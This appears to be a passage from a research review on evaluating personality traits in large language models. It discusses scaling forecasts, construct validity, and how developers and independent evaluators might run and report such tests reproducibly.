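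Traits may be harder to forecast than abilities because developers choose a chatbot's manner. A developer could tune a model to be warmer without changing its mathematics score, and the curve would not predict the change. A fair test would hold out all of one developer's models as well as the strongest models. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they removed one developer at a time. The correlation across their 18 models was 0.02, but it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer they removed.

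Researchers also disagree about what the components measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that observational scaling confuses ability with size, because its main component correlates with log parameter count. An alternative model that separates ability from size made better predictions on most of the unfamiliar tasks tested. This confusion may do little harm if a researcher only wants to forecast a closed model's trait score, but it matters more if they claim that greater ability, rather than greater size, causes a trait to change.

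### Tests by developers and by outsiders with special access

Developers can run tests on their own models that outside researchers can't run at any budget. They know each model's size, can read its activations and the probabilities it assigns to each answer option, and can compare the base version with the tuned one. They may also have smaller models from the same training programme, which would let them test a range of sizes up to the frontier models. Serapio-García and colleagues had such access to Google's models, which let them compare Flan-PaLM at 8B, 62B and 540B.

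Test results from a model's developer aren't independent. The developer decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and has a commercial interest in a model that appears stable and pleasant. It could also train a model on the questionnaire, deliberately or not. Outsiders who can't repeat the test can't easily detect either problem.

Results are also harder to reproduce, though published records can help. Wang and colleagues released the logs and scripts from their tests, so anyone can redo the analysis without contacting a developer. Generating new answers is less certain, because it depends on online services whose exact version and routing they couldn't fully control. Outsiders may have no way to query a developer's internal model, in which case they can check the calculations but can't repeat the test.

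A researcher could reduce these problems by writing the test and letting the developer run it. The researcher would publish the items, prompts, scoring rules and forecast beforehand, and the developer would return every answer with the model's version and numerical precision. If the script also tested an open-weight model, the researcher could run that model independently and compare the results as a partial check. A match would show that the developer can run the script correctly, but it wouldn't prove that the developer treated its own model the same way.

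Outside evaluators could run the script themselves under an agreement with the developer. Their results would be more independent if the agreement let them keep the raw answers and publish without the developer's approval. Other researchers would still have to trust the evaluators until someone else gained the same access.

The report a developer publishes with a new model, often called a system card, would be a natural place for personality test results. But readers could learn little about the effect of size from a single trait score. To show whether findings from small models hold for larger ones, the developer would need to report results from the same test on smaller models in the same family, with the prompts and the answers to each item.
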